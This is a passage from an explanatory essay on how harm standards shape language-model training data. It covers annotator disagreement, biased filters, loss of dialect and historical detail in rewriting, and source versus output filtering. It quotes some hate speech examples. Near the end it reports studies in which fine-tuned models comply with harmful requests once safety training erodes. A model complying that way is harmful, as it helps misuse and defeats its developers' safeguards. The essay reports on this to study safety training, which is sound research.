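To compare descriptions, the researchers measured how much each one lowered the second model's loss. Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information about the rater, 0.90 with her past ratings and 0.93 with her profile. The ratings lower the loss by 0.10 and the profile by 0.07, so the profile preserves 70% of the usable information in the ratings. On the four large datasets in the study, the best profiles preserved more than 70%. They were also more informative than demographics on every dataset that recorded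 demographics except a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology explain a good deal.

On conversations from DICES, a chatbot safety dataset, dividing annotators into two profiles, one with a high tolerance for offensive language and one with a strong reaction to it, preserved 60% of the information. With four profiles, the clusters cut across demographic groups almost evenly. A developer who balanced her annotators by age and race could therefore still have a pool that was mostly tolerant or mostly sensitive.

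A person could read her own profile and correct it, but profiles are guesses. Someone who labels the tenant's sentence harmless may enjoy insults or just dislike landlords, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the first model may pick one explanation arbitrarily. They also raise a privacy problem, since people may not want a company to infer their values from their ratings.

### Scoring a predicted distribution

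Accuracy is an inadequate score when the target is a distribution, because predictions that 51% of people will object and that 99% will object both count as "harmful".

Cross-entropy works well for training but is an awkward replacement as a score. If annotators split evenly between two labels, a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.69. If they all agree, a poor prediction that gives their label a probability of only 60% has a cross-entropy of 0.51, which looks better because lower values are meant to indicate better predictions. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) therefore dropped it as the score for the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition (LeWiDi), which they organised and describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*.

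For unordered labels, they used Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. If annotators split 55% to 45% and the model predicts 75% to 25%, the distance is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. For scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale each share would have to move. If everyone rates a comment 1, predicting that everyone will choose 2 gives a distance of 1, and predicting 4 gives 3. Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases.

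Fifteen teams submitted predictions on four datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could predict the label distribution, the labels of individual annotators, or both. Unlike the 2023 competition, this one included no dataset on offensive language, so its results are only indirectly relevant to harm standards.

The three highest-ranked systems all predicted each annotator's labels first, then combined them into distributions. The winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model trained on more than 40 other datasets with recorded disagreement. To predict an annotator's label, its prompt included as many of that annotator's earlier labels as would fit. Those examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place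 system, which used a similar method with ten earlier examples per annotator. Demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity, helped other teams more, but those teams used smaller models.

On irony, the only dataset with two labels, Opt-ICL's average Manhattan distance was 0.422, so its estimate of the share of annotators who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average. A baseline that gave every text the most common distribution in the training data was off by about 26. Opt-ICL mispredicted individual annotators' labels 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. Part of the error in the distributions comes from the targets, because a typical text had only about five annotators.

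Results were better on the paraphrase and sentence-pair datasets, each labeled throughout by the same four annotators. But the best systems on those datasets also used the annotators' written explanations, which a developer sorting millions of web pages would not have.

Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025*, extended DisCo with information about the annotators and entered it on three of the datasets. Its predicted distributions scored worse than the most-common-distribution baseline on all three.

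Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore shows how well systems predict annotators whose labels they were trained on, and gives little evidence of how well they would predict the wider public. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), which reports on an earlier competition, had already called for more thought about how to evaluate tasks on which people often disagree.

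### The HateXplain comparison

Muhumuza and colleagues also used HateXplain, with its three annotators per post, to test several of these methods. They trained one classifier on majority labels, another on soft labels and a third with a head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. They then measured how often each one matched the majority label:

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
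|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on which all annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training methods can't fix disputed labels, and that developers should change the annotation itself, for instance by replacing the three categories with a 1-to-5 scale. A scale may well be an improvement, but the accuracy figures don't show that the methods failed.

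If 60% of all crowd-workers would label each post in a large set "hate speech" and 40% would label it "offensive", a model that had learned these proportions exactly would always answer "hate speech". When three random workers label a post and all agree, they choose "hate speech" 77% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority chooses it only 60% of the time. The model would therefore score 77% on agreed posts and 60% on disputed ones, and this 17-point gap would come entirely from chance in which three people labelled each post.

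Real posts vary more than this, so the example doesn't show how much of the 22-point gap is luck. But it does show that about 58% accuracy on disputed posts may be close to the best any model could achieve. Accuracy against a majority label is a particularly poor test of soft labels, which are meant to preserve the dissenting third. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic, reviews the case for comparing predicted and observed distributions instead. By that standard, the modest drop in confidence from 0.71 to 0.65 counts in favour of soft labels.

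Combining the heads' outputs creates a further problem. Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the probabilities from 106 heads to get one answer. (They attribute this rule to Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, who in fact took a vote.) If 60 heads are fairly sure that a post is offensive and 46 are equally sure that it is hate speech, averaging gives "offensive", just as a vote would. The heads preserve the minority's view through training, but the final answer omits it. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest jury learning as a stronger test, but HateXplain lacks the demographic information that jury learning requires.

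None of this fully explains the score of 24.5%, since the other two classifiers did much better on the same test. A shortage of data is a likely cause. Some heads were trained on as few as 50 posts, while annotators in the Gab dataset had labelled about 4,800 each on average.

### Few annotators, and models in their place

Most datasets have too few annotators per text to measure a distribution well. Xu and colleagues list averages between 3.3 and 8.7 for four of their five datasets. If 28% of the population would object to the tenant's sentence, three annotators can only produce an estimate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. There is a 37% chance that none of them will object. The typical error of the estimate shrinks slowly as the developer hires more people:

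| Annotators | Typical error (standard error) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 26 percentage points |
| 5 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.5 |

A classifier can partly make up for this by learning from many similar texts. Still, having a hundred annotators label each of a million documents would require a hundred million labels, so developers are tempted to use language models to predict how people would label them.

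In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models of five sizes the original annotation guidelines and tested how well they predicted the split in human labels for hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Repeated runs of one model were a poor substitute for a group of annotators. In more than 90% of comparisons, asking a model directly what percentage of annotators would say yes worked better than running it ten times and counting its answers.

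On 1,000 randomly chosen Gab posts, the best language model set-up estimated the share of annotators who saw hate speech with an average error of 13.5 percentage points. A much smaller model trained on human labels had an average error of 11.5 points. But on 200 posts that sharply divided annotators, the best language model was off by 17 points and the best small model by about 25.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because Ni and colleagues had chosen divided posts in which between a third and two thirds of annotators saw hate speech. A constant answer of "50%" would have been off by at most 16.7 points. The models had no information about how the posts were selected, and always answering "50%" would work badly on ordinary posts. But the result means that even the best models often failed to recognise when annotators were evenly divided.

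Models trained to reason at length on problems with one correct answer, such as mathematics, did worse on the divided posts than ordinary chat models, losing 82% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found that these models usually assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. The ordinary models took more account of differences in people's backgrounds, and they improved when prompted to reason step by step. Larger models were better overall, but size helped more with predicting the majority label than with predicting disagreement.

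These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but later studies suggest that the problem remains. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares the two kinds of distribution on emotions and finds that models reproduce the labels but not the uncertainty. When Xu and colleagues asked a model to play annotators with particular demographic traits, its labels matched people's only moderately well. Using several models adds some variety. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of examples, but it cites earlier findings that models disagree with each other less than people do.

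Models may be more useful for finding disputed texts than for measuring the dispute. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators and found that the models' labels differed from people's, and from each other's, mostly on texts that also divided people. A developer who could afford 3,000 human labels for 1,000 texts might therefore use models to pick out the 100 most disputed texts and get 30 labels for each. But models may miss some disputes, and if they all label the tenant's sentence harmless, no old person will be asked about it.

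## What filtering and rewriting remove, and from whom

Any harm standard flags some people's text more often than other people's. Rewriting keeps text that filtering would delete, but the new version may lose details the standard doesn't cover, such as the writer's dialect or the date of an event. A developer can count flagged texts to see whose writing is selected, but has to compare the originals with the rewrites to see how that writing changed.

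### Who the filters flag

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on selection. The audit ran seven systems on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in many training sets. Four of the systems filter training data. Hatebase is a list of slurs, Shutterstock is a blocklist of mostly sexual words, and Dolma and HateBERT are classifiers. The other three, Meta's Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, are guardrails. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged, grouped by whom the sentences mentioned.

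| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Shutterstock and the three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people (those who are not transgender). Hatebase flagged mentions of transgender people less often because its list lacks vocabulary associated with them. A developer who relied on Hatebase would presumably also let through more abuse aimed at transgender people.

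Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't mean that the blocklist would delete three quarters of the web's sentences about transgender people. Stranisci and Hardmeier had earlier tested filters on the same crawl and counted all mentions of named people, flagged or not. In that test, the Shutterstock list removed 2.3% of the sentences about Western men and 4.2% of those about Western women. Every other harm filter they tested removed less than 1% of the sentences about any group.

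Looking only at flagged sentences can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose the blocklist flags 30 of 1,000 sentences that mention transgender people and 30 of 1,000 that mention cisgender people. Other filters flag 10 more in the first set and 30 more in the second. The blocklist then accounts for 75% of the flagged sentences in the first set (30 of 40) and 50% in the second (30 of 60), a ratio of 1.5, even though it flagged 3% of each set.

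The guardrails weren't used to select the 72,659 sentences, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to them directly. But their classifications partly agree with the blocklist's (kappa is about 0.5 for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 for Llama Guard). If an unusually large share of the sentences about transgender people had been selected because they contained sexual words, the guardrails would flag those sentences more often too. The results from the four systems are therefore not independent evidence.

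The gap between men and women is better established, because it also appears in Stranisci and Hardmeier's count of all mentions, where women had the highest removal rate under each of the five harm filters. Part of the gap comes from filters removing what they were built to remove. Among the Western women in the removed sentences, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the full sample. A developer may well want to remove pornography, but doing so will probably remove more sentences about women than about men.

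The audit's most extreme figures are for Central Americans. Shutterstock flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while HateBERT flagged 0.4%. Bias in the systems could contribute, but rates so close to 100% may come from a few documents, such as an advertisement that repeats one phrase many times. The audit's confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, even when many come from the same page.

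Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students on an internship judge 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. The percentages could be quite different for flagged text in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. They could also be different for readers from elsewhere.

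Dolma had flagged a sentence about scraping skin from a wart to examine it, and one student wanted to keep it for people who have warts. Of the sentences about sex work, the students marked 41 for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, including an advertisement for webcam performers. They marked 22 for keeping because sex workers would otherwise become less visible, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad. The students could have applied either reason to either advertisement. They could choose only between keeping and removing, so their answers don't show whether they would have accepted a rewrite.

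### Dialect as a sign of harm

The audit measured how filters treat text about a group. Earlier research looked at text written by members of a group, mostly in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. In 2019, a team led by Maarten Sap found that systems for detecting toxic language associated features of this dialect with toxicity. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), found the same tendency in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) explains that such systems therefore suppress Black authors' speech more often than other people's.

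The labels seem to be a major cause. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) describe a high correlation between annotators' perceptions of toxicity and signs of the dialect, which models then tend to amplify. A classifier is trained to predict the labels, so if annotators call tweets in the dialect toxic more often, it can learn to use the dialect's grammar as a clue, even though nobody asked the annotators to judge grammar.

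A blocklist has no labels to learn from, but it can have a similar effect. In 2021, Dodge and others examined C4, a training set that Google made by deleting every page with a word on the Shutterstock list, and found that the list had disproportionately removed African American English. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, later counted documents in the dialect in C4 with and without the blocklist:

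| | Without the blocklist | With the blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Documents classified as African American English | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The blocklist bans words for reasons unrelated to grammar, but it also changed the mix of grammatical features in the documents left for training. Before filtering, the feature Deas and colleagues detected most often was the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he at home". Afterwards, it was much less prominent.

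These counts come from a classifier that often mistook other text for the dialect. When three native speakers checked samples, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so some of the 37% must be pages about hip-hop. The native speakers also thought much of the genuine dialect text was unsuitable for a language model to imitate, for instance because it reinforced stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on which texts (kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and about 0 for stereotypes). Restoring everything the blocklist deleted would not by itself give a model a good picture of how Black Americans write.

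Harm filters cause only part of the loss. Many developers also use quality filters, which keep text that resembles sources considered well written, such as Wikipedia. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, these removed between 11% and 45% of mentions, far more than any harm filter, but left most of the toxic sentences in place. Gururangan and others (2022) found that one quality filter preferred articles from school newspapers in richer, better educated and more urban parts of the United States. Lucy and others (2024) used people's descriptions of themselves on their own websites to study whose pages filters remove, and found cultural biases in filters meant to select English text.

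Quality filtering often happens before anyone applies a harm standard. Maini and colleagues began their rewriting pipeline with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Deas and colleagues classified only 0.0009% of its documents as African American English, the lowest share in any dataset they examined, so the rewriting model had hardly any of the dialect left to alter.

In other datasets, a pipeline that rewrites whatever a classifier flags will select text with the same biases as a filter that uses that classifier. If the classifier treats the omission of "is" as a sign of toxicity, the pipeline will rewrite a disproportionate amount of text by Black authors. What those authors lose then depends on the rewriting model.

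### A postcard from Duluth

Maini and colleagues show a text before and after rewriting. The original, from an online gallery, describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Much of the page is clutter, such as an invitation to sign in and comment. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the text as a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture.

| | Original page | Opening of the rewrite |
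|---|---|---|
| Place | Duluth, Minnesota | "Our country" |
| Date | 1920 | "A long time ago" |
| Victims | Three Black people | "Some people" |
| Scene | Two are hanging and one is on the ground | People are hanging from trees |
| Postcards | "Popular souvenirs in the U.S." | One postcard |
| Cause | Not stated | Racism and a lack of respect |
| Judgment | None | Very hurtful; everyone deserves kindness |

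The rewrite keeps the postcard, the hanging and the word "lynchings". It also adds a cause and a moral judgment, which many readers would consider improvements on the original caption. A twelve-year-old would probably learn more from the conversation than from the gallery page.

But Llama seems to have replaced a particular lynching with a typical one. Its version leaves out every detail that would let someone look the event up. It mentions racism only when the child asks why the lynching happened, and the opening never identifies the victims as Black. Maini and colleagues print only the opening, so a later line may supply some of this. Llama also invented the trees, since the mob in Duluth used a lamp post.

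Perhaps the most important loss is the sentence about souvenirs, which shows that lynching had an audience, including people who bought pictures of it and mailed them to friends. In the rewrite, "some people" did hurtful things a long time ago, and nobody else seems to have been involved. The prompt told Llama to discuss the original ideas without omitting them, but also required every line to be safe out of context. A sentence calling pictures of murdered people popular might well fail that requirement, even though it states a historical fact.

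The rewrite also changes who is speaking to whom. The parent blames the lynchings on a lack of respect for "people who are different from us". The victims were Black, so "us" appears to mean people who are not Black. A Black parent would hardly describe the victims that way. The original caption has no "us", and a reader of any race can take it as addressed to them.

Having many sources on an event offers little protection against lost details if Llama habitually replaces particulars with generalities. Other pages about the Duluth lynchings contain much the same material as this one, so the classifier would probably flag many of them too, and Llama would rewrite them under the same instructions. If Llama lost the date and place from this page by accident, a model could still learn them from the other pages.

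### Why a similarity score misses the difference

A developer can't read millions of rewrites, so she needs an automatic measure of how much each one preserves. The usual choice is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors **a** and **b**, the cosine similarity is

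cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

where **a** · **b** multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

HSPD, the pipeline that rewrites hate speech and ranks the candidates partly by similarity, shows how this can go wrong. In the tests where Shao and colleagues removed one component at a time, the average similarity between originals and rewrites was between 0.84 and 0.87. They also publish some of the pairs:

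- A writer who wants to stab the members of a Muslim family one by one becomes a writer who, on seeing "your family", wants "to intervene harshly".
- An obscene complaint about foreigners becomes "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on."
- "Noisy black chicks" become "quite noisy chicks".
- An insult that calls someone a coward and uses a slur for gay men becomes a request not to be a coward, with "please" where the slur was.

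The rewrites no longer identify the family as Muslim or the women as black, but they keep the word "chicks". They also change the writer's dislike of foreigners to having no objection to them. A model trained on these sentences would learn less about whom people threaten and insult, and it would learn something false about what the writer thought of foreigners.

A small calculation shows why similarity can stay high through all this. Imagine an embedding with only two numbers, one for the topic of a text and one for its attitude to that topic. Most of what distinguishes one text from another is the topic, so let that number be larger. The complaint about foreigners might be (3, 1), and a text with the opposite attitude (3, −1). Their similarity is

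(9 − 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

A neutral text about foreigners, with the vector (3, 0), would have a similarity of about 0.95 to the complaint. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and no single number represents attitude, but texts with different attitudes still get similar vectors whenever topic accounts for most of the vector. A single word such as "Muslim" or "don't" changes the vector only slightly, even when it greatly changes what the sentence means.

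An average of 0.87 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated posts from the same dataset are. If two insults about different groups typically scored 0.7, much of the 0.87 would reflect what all hate speech has in common.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge much of this, warning that stronger detoxification can make text more conservative or template-like and weaken its tone and style, including sarcasm and emotional intensity. They also report that rewriting removed many non-standard spellings. After GPT2-XL was trained on the rewritten texts, the variety of two-word sequences in its output fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.22 on their measure. They attribute the decline to more moderate vocabulary, which may explain part of it, but the loss is large for a method called "semantic-preserving".

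### What happens to "kindly do the needful"

HSPD rewrites hate speech, so the loss of tone is arguably intended. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) tested what models do to text that needs no detoxifying. They collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English. They used three prompts to ask five small open models to improve the texts, and checked whether 108 expressions typical of the first three varieties remained.

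In one example from Indian English, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly". The task is the same, but "kindly" expressed respect for someone's position in a hierarchy, and "please" does this much less. When prompted to make text more professional and grammatical, the models removed 71.5% of such markers of politeness and social position. They also removed 56.3% of grammatical markers, such as "discuss about", and 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary, such as "prepone" (to move something earlier).

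The models removed 53.1% of the markers under the "professional" prompt, but Navneet and colleagues' headline figure, which covers all three prompts, is an average erasure of only 10.3% per output. Combining the prompts explains little of the gap, since the average for the "professional" prompt alone was 11.6%. A more likely explanation is that the average includes texts with no markers to lose. The dataset contains only 624 markers in 1,490 texts, so most texts have none. Navneet and colleagues write that they excluded such texts, but they report each model's average over all 1,490. If texts without markers counted as zero erasure, and the markers were concentrated in about 22% of the texts, losing 53% of the markers would produce an average of roughly 11.6%.

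The 53% figure is therefore the relevant one for someone who writes "do the needful", but it has limits. A program searched for the expressions, and no speakers of the three varieties judged the results. The "professional" prompt also encourages a model to standardise, whereas Jiang and colleagues told Gemini to keep the colloquial flavour of 4chan posts. Navneet and colleagues found that asking a model to preserve regional expressions reduced average erasure by 29%, which leaves most of the loss in place.

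In the study, the models whose rewrites were more similar to the originals also erased more markers. This order held across all five models, from Mistral-7B, which had the highest average similarity (0.86) and erased the most markers, to Qwen3-8B, which had the lowest (0.59) and erased the fewest. A developer who chose a rewriting model by similarity would therefore have picked the one that erased the most. Five models are too few to establish a rule, and Qwen3-8B may have kept markers partly by making other changes, such as adding text around the original. But the result does show that a high similarity score shouldn't be treated as evidence that a writer's voice has survived.

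*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) offers an explanation for why the losses go in one direction. Language models favour forms that were frequent in their training data, and these usually belong to the prestigious variety of a language. A model therefore drifts towards that variety each time it rewrites, unless something prevents it. The paper is conceptual work on dialect resources and reports no experiments, but its explanation fits both the missing "kindly" and the trees in the Duluth conversation, since in both cases the model replaced something specific with something more common.

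The drift is hard to undo because many originals can lead to the same rewrite. Zaghouani gives an example from Gulf Arabic, where a conventional spelling system turns *chinna* into *kinna*. Other words already have the *k*, so a reader of the standardised text can't tell which ones a speaker would pronounce with *ch*. Similarly, an Indian clerk's "kindly" and an American manager's "please" may both appear as "please" in the next model's training data, with nothing to show which word each writer used.

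### What rewriting saves

The main argument for rewriting is that it can preserve part of a text that would otherwise often be deleted. Jiang and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from an experiment on private information. They had a model invent 10,000 companies, each with a current chief executive, whose name counted as public, and a future one, whose name counted as secret. They then trained models on the original data, on data redacted by a commercial detection service, and on data rewritten by a language model.

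| Training data | Correct answers about public names | Correct answers about secret names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted by the detection service | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

The detection service could identify people's names but not which of them were secret, so it removed them all. Rewriting protected the secret names and kept most of the useful knowledge. If we care only about facts of this kind, rewriting is clearly better.

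For the 4chan posts, Jiang and colleagues tested the same thing with a quiz. A model trained on the rewritten posts answered 92% of the questions correctly. But Gemini had written the questions while rewriting the posts, so the quiz could only test what Gemini had considered a fact. One post called the novelist George R. R. Martin a hack and compared the depth of his books to a Denny's breakfast menu. From that post, Gemini wrote a question about which restaurant has the Grand Slam menu. A model could answer it correctly without knowing that anyone disliked Martin's books.

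Removing abuse can also make a false claim look more reliable. One poster wrote, amid insults, that 49% of England was leftist and that no leftists had voted for Brexit. In Gemini's version, nearly half of English voters "identify as left-leaning", and not one of them supported Brexit. The claim is still false, but it now sounds like a survey finding, and readers no longer see the swearing that suggested the source may be unreliable.

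Jiang and colleagues also argue that rewriting preserves the diversity of real data. They took 10,000 examples each from the original posts, the rewritten posts and the conversations Gemini had invented, and measured how similar the examples in each set were to one another. ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences and is lower for more diverse sets, was 0.0037 for the originals, 0.0038 for the rewrites and 0.012 for the invented conversations. The average distance between embeddings, which is higher for more diverse sets, was 1.1 for the rewrites and 0.99 for the invented conversations, and they report that the rewrites were slightly more diverse than the originals on this measure.

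This is good evidence that rewriting real posts yields more varied text than asking a model to invent some. It doesn't show that each post survived, because the figures compare the texts in a dataset with each other and never compare a rewrite with its original. Shuffling the rewrites so that each one replaced the wrong post would leave both figures unchanged. They would also stay high if Gemini had given every poster the same polite manner, because a post about electric motors shares few words with one about Brexit even when both are polite.

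Some of 4chan's human style seems to have survived the rewriting. When Jiang and colleagues used Gemini to detect text written by a language model, it missed 31% of the answers from a model trained on the rewritten posts, compared with 4% before that training. But it still detected the other 69%, and text can sound human without keeping a particular group's way of writing.

How much of a text's value survives rewriting depends on whether that value lies in its facts or its wording. A rewrite can keep a fact, such as a chief executive's name, that a filter would delete. A dialect exists only in the wording, so a rewrite in standard English removes it as completely as deletion does. Suppose the makers of C4 had rewritten the 30 million blocked pages in standard English instead of deleting them. The dataset would still have had 280,604 documents classified as African American English, but out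 of 395 million instead of 365 million. Their share would have been 0.071%, compared with 0.077% after deletion.

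## Whether changing the source differs from filtering the output

A developer who doesn't want to impose one harm standard on everybody could leave the tenant's complaint about the stingy old goat in the training data and rely on an output filter. The filter would need a harm standard too, so this only helps if a single standard is easier to justify at the output than at the source. It might be, because a filter affects fewer uses of the model, a developer can change it more easily, the people it affects are more likely to notice it, and different communities can use different filters.

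### How far each standard reaches

An output filter affects only the system that includes it. If a company puts one in its chatbot, a linguist who downloads the underlying model to study insults can use it without the filter. Rewriting the training data affects the company, the linguist, and anyone who fine-tunes the model, meaning trains it further on a smaller dataset.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One was to fine-tune the model on non-toxic comments, which is close to changing the source. Another was an output filter, which had the model write ten continuations of a text and returned the least toxic. Fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially those in African American English and those containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The output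 filter did not change the model's predictions.

People who only read the model's answers would have noticed less difference. When crowd-workers compared the continuations with those of the untreated model, every method did worse on prompts in African American English than on the same prompts in white-aligned English. The filter and the fine-tuning both relied on labels from Civil Comments. The researchers had discarded comments that between 10% and 50% of raters called toxic, so neither method could learn from those disagreements. Moving a standard from the source to the output therefore helps people who reuse a model more than people who chat with it.

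A filter can also introduce a bias that the model lacks. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety systems for image generators. Without a filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced about equally toxic images regardless of the prompt's dialect, but the filters missed toxic prompts more often when they were in dialect.

Standards can also spread from one model to another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned models to favour one group's answers to contested survey questions, then used them to train smaller models. The smaller models picked up the preferences even when their training examples contained no explicit opinion questions. So a preference can spread between models without ever having been in the pre-training data. An output filter's standard can spread too, because if another developer trains a model on a chatbot's filtered answers,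 the filter becomes a source-level intervention for that model. Maini and colleagues published 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, and anyone who trains on it also adopts their rubric.

### What survives fine-tuning

The main argument for working at the source is that the results last. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after pre-training. Maini and colleagues argue that this only suppresses what the model has learned, so later training can easily bring it back. They pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of their web data, then trained each in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the model pre-trained on raw text and the one pre-trained with all their interventions both complied with hardly any harmful requests.

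The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unrelated to safety. The table gives the attack success rate afterwards, which is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with.

| Pre-training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only texts scoring 0, the safest | 43.8% |
| The safest texts, plus rewrites of texts scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
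| The same, plus refusals made from texts scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model easier to misuse than training on raw text did. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Rewriting more than made up for this, but it accounts for only 5.2 of the 18.8 points between raw text and the final version. The refusals and moral lessons, both made from the most harmful texts, account for the other 13.6. (The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but by its own figures moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points and refusals lowered it by 8.5.)

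The experiment also treats all texts scoring 1 to 3 as one group, so it can't show whether rewriting "damn" or a mention of somebody's faith made the model any safer. Those are the rewrites people are most likely to dispute.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the same interventions began. Some models saw only the safest text for the first 20% or 60% of pre-training. With ordinary text generation, starting after about 20% gave the best protection once the models had been trained on the maths problems. When a search procedure steered the model away from the token that marks unsafe text, starting at the beginning worked best. Models whose interventions started later also saw fewer rewritten texts, so the experiment can't fully separate timing from quantity, although seeing more of these texts didn't always make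 a model safer.

Starting the interventions later in training could make a standard slightly easier to revise, because the developer could return to a saved copy of the model and repeat only the rest of the training. But if the interventions start 20% of the way through, the developer still has to repeat the other 80%, and the saved copy already reflects the old standard's choice of safe text.

Changing an output filter may take no more than a new threshold or a new prompt. Retraining takes far more computing time. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, say that a single pre-training run of even a relatively simple model, in the style of Google's BERT from 2018, takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor. They give this as one reason why research on removing bias before or during pre-training is rare. Large developers train new models regularly, so they can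 correct a bad standard in the next one, but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

### Whether contested norms last as well

Changing the training data is attractive for safety because the resulting rules can survive fine-tuning by someone who wants to misuse the model. But they may also survive fine-tuning by someone who thinks they are wrong. That persistence is a clear advantage for a rule against helping people build bombs, but a community that disagrees with a rule against insulting landlords may be unable to remove it.

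This is a serious problem only if contested norms persist the way refusals do. The attack success rates above don't measure this, because they come from benchmarks of clearly harmful requests. Fine-tuning could quickly remove a model's habit of discussing religion as if to a twelve-year-old while leaving its refusal to write malware intact.

Research on model internals suggests that refusals and moral judgments develop differently. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tracked the open model OLMo-3 through its training. The internal directions that represent moral distinctions had settled by the end of pre-training. Later training rotated them by about 40 degrees, after which they stayed stable. The mechanism for refusing requests had only a weak precursor in pre-training, and later training built most of it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026)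 also found that later training modifies moral structure already created in pre-training. Norms from pre-training data might therefore last longer than refusals. But these findings describe internal geometry, and a model could keep the same internal directions while changing its answers to moral questions.

A more direct test concerns compassion for animals, a value that people dispute. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that had received extra training on 3,000 synthetic texts on the subject. It scored 60.2% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness lowered the score to 35.7%. The same amount of fine-tuning on programming instead produced a score of 65.2%, not significantly different from the original. Ordinary later training can therefore weaken a contested value unintentionally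 or leave it intact, depending on what the training covers.

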